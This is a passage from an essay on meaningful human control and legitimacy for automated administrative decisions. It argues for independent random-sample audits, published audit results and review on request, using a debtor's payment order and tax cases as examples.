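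Neither condition requires a human to take part in each case. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of this field, notes that a system has to capture human moral reasons even where people influence the outcome only indirectly. A human's presence also doesn't guarantee that a system meets the conditions. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* observes that people can be technically in the loop, or legally liable, and still be unable to steer a system. The clerk who approves 400 orders an hour is in that position, and an officer who audits 300 cases thoroughly and can switch the program off may well have more control.

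Tracking also gives the audit a more demanding test than whether the program followed its instructions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly but not their more distant ones. For example, a payment order program can check every form exactly as the court wants and still fail to serve the procedure's purpose, which is to collect real debts. The same paper reports the view that a system must respond to the reasons that ought to count, not merely to those that move the people in charge. Otherwise, a program that did everything a ministry wanted would be under meaningful control even if the ministry wanted only money.

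It is less clear who decides which reasons ought to count. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with doctors, notes that applying the first condition requires establishing whose moral reasons are relevant, and so which norms and values the system should follow. A legislature can do much of this for a tax or a payment order. The auditors should then ask whether the program responds to reasons that matter to the people it binds. Ben's illness is such a reason because it kept him from opening his post, but the program has no information about it.

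The two conditions were designed to keep someone responsible for what a machine does. But a person can be responsible for a decision without having the right to bind others by it, as a general may be fully responsible for an attack he had no right to order. If a program meets the conditions, there is good reason to think that someone is responsible for it, but Ben can still ask why that person may take his money.

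### Who controls the people with the power

Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, answers a version of that question for states. He argues that a state's power is legitimate to the extent that its citizens share equally in controlling it, through elections and ways of contesting what it does. He thinks good results are not enough, because a benevolent dictator could also deliver a just and efficient system of law, and he quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Nor does he think legitimacy requires each citizen's consent.

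Applied to programs, this theory helps the case for occasional involvement, because it doesn't require anyone to approve each decision or Ben to agree to it. But the theory also implies that control by officials is not enough. If a court officer may take over any case whenever she likes, without giving reasons, Ben depends on her goodwill as well as on the program. She might rescue a friend's case and leave his alone, so her power to intervene would need a check, just as the program does.

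A standing power should therefore come with published grounds for using it, a duty to give reasons, and a record that outsiders can inspect. The officer should be free to act on a ground that nobody foresaw, since that is much of the reason for having her, but she should have to explain it afterwards. The public also needs to see the audit results, because citizens cannot share in control over a program if only the ministry knows that it gets one case in twenty wrong.

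German tax law provides for less disclosure than this. When the present rules were still a bill, the trade union ver.di pointed out that neither the instructions on which cases to check nor the test parameters would become public. Some secrecy is justified because a taxpayer who knew that the system flagged travel costs above 3,000 euros could claim 2,990. With random sampling, an authority can publish its sampling rate and the errors it found, because nobody can use that information to avoid selection.

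### The people whose cases nobody checks

Someone whose case stays unchecked can complain of unequal treatment. Two tenants may have lost for the same bad reason, and only one has her case corrected because a computer happened to select it. This complaint is weaker against a fair draw than against a trigger or an officer's choice, because a fair draw gives each tenant the same chance of review. But equal chances are no longer a good justification once the audit has revealed the mistake. The court then knows that the mistake has probably affected others too, and fairness requires it to look for them.

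Selection can also be a burden. A taxpayer whose return is randomly selected has to find receipts and may pay more than a neighbour with the same income. This seems acceptable because both owed the tax anyway. It would be less acceptable for the authority to use the sample to punish honest mistakes, so a randomly selected person should pay the tax due but no penalty for an honest mistake that the program would have let through.

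The complaint about isolated errors cannot be answered this way. In the example, 400 of the 1,000 errors had no common cause. The audit will find about one of them, and reopening the batch of receipts will not correct the rest. If Ben's order is wrong because Anna typed 900 instead of 90, he needs someone to review his case when he asks. Random audits cannot replace review on request, but they can help the court improve it. For instance, if an audit shows that only 8% of the people who were wronged had objected, something is wrong with the court's letters or deadlines.

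The law also treats unchecked decisions as fully automated. Sargeant and colleagues add that, where a system refers only uncertain cases for independent human judgment, the rest may be fully automated in substance even if somebody nominally approves them. An EU authority that relies on sampling therefore still needs a law that authorises the automated decisions, but the people affected keep the safeguards they might have lost if somebody had nominally approved each decision.

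### When sampling could support a binding decision

An authority that binds third parties but checks only some of its decisions has to offer them a free review on request, because nothing else catches the isolated errors. It also has to make sure they receive notice of the decision. The random audit should test both by contacting people as well as reading files. If 30 of 300 people say they never received the order, the court has a problem that improving the program's reasoning would not solve.

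The auditors need independence and the power to act. They should work for a body that gains nothing from a low error rate, such as a court of audit, and choose the sample themselves. If they find a fault that could affect others, they should be able to suspend that type of decision until the program is fixed. Otherwise the authority can keep collecting while it discusses their report. The law should also specify in advance how the authority will find the other people affected, who pays them, and how far back it must go.

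Audits of sampled cases should also cover effects on people outside the case. If the auditor checks only whether Ben owed the money, Anna's attachment will count as correct, even if 300 euros came from his partner's share of the account. The auditor also has to check who else lost money and whether they heard of the attachment in time. A separate sample of joint accounts would make this easier, because an ordinary sample of 300 attachments might include too few of them to show a pattern. A trigger for accounts with a second holder would protect the partner more directly, because an officer would see the case before any money moved.

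Sampling works best where there are many similar decisions, an auditor can establish the right answer, and the authority can undo a mistake, as with tax assessments, late fees and most payment orders. It gives little protection where a country makes only a few hundred decisions of a given kind each year, such as decisions to remove children from violent homes, because an informative sample would include nearly all of them. It is also unsuitable where a mistake is irreversible, as with a wrongful deportation, because the audit comes too late to help the person affected.
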